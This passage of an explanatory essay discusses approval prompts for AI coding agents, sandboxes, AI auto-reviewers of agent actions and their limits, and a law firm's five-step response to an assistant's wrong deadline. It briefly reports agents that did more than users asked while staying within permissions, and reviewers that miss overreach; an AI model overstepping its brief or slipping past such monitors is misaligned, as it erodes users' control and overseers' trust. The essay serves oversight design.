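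Many approval prompts don't give people enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

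Approval prompts should work better when they are rare. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to reduce them, using 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what the agent can reach or change. The other 720 would previously have interrupted the user. Instead, a separate AI agent reviewed them and approved 713. After the seven rejections, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in the other three.

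The sandbox removed most of the interruptions before any AI had to judge an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep, because each new capability needs its own settings. OpenAI's automatic reviewer caught 90.3% of test cases in which an agent overreached, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security. The reviewer is also an AI, so it may share some of the agent's blind spots.

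In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described screening actions by risk as an academic idea that no product used, although OpenAI had released its version in April. Anthropic made its own version the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could undo an action. It also describes agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user had asked, which such prompts won't catch. The law firm could use a single prompt, just before filing, that lists each citation its software couldn't confirm and the lawyer who has read it. If the prompt appeared for every saved draft, lawyers would soon stop reading it.

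### After a failure

When a wrong output gets through, the firm should assume that the same weakness has let others through. Suppose a client points out that an email gave the wrong appeal deadline. The firm could respond in five steps:

1. **Trace other outputs from the same workflow.** Stop the assistant from answering questions about deadlines, then check its earlier answers, starting with deadlines that haven't passed. Search for copies too, because someone may have pasted the answer into a template.
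2. **Correct the record.** Tell every client who received a wrong date, and correct any advice that relied on it. Deleting the error isn't enough if its conclusion stays in place, as happened in *Couvrette*.
3. **Find which check failed.** Establish whether the check was missing, whether someone skipped it, or whether they did it and missed the error. Each needs a different repair.
4. **Make a repair that doesn't rely on memory.** The Joint Commission's *Guidelines for Development of Strong Corrective Actions*, written for hospitals, call for at least one stronger or intermediate action for each root cause, and warn that training or a new policy is unlikely to be enough alone. The firm could have software calculate deadlines from the court's rules.
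5. **Measure again.** Plant the same kind of error in copies of old emails and count how many get through. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), for hospital risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days and audits to confirm that the change has lasted 12 to 18 months.

The associate who sent the email is probably the best source on what went wrong at the third step, which is another reason not to punish her for trusting the assistant.
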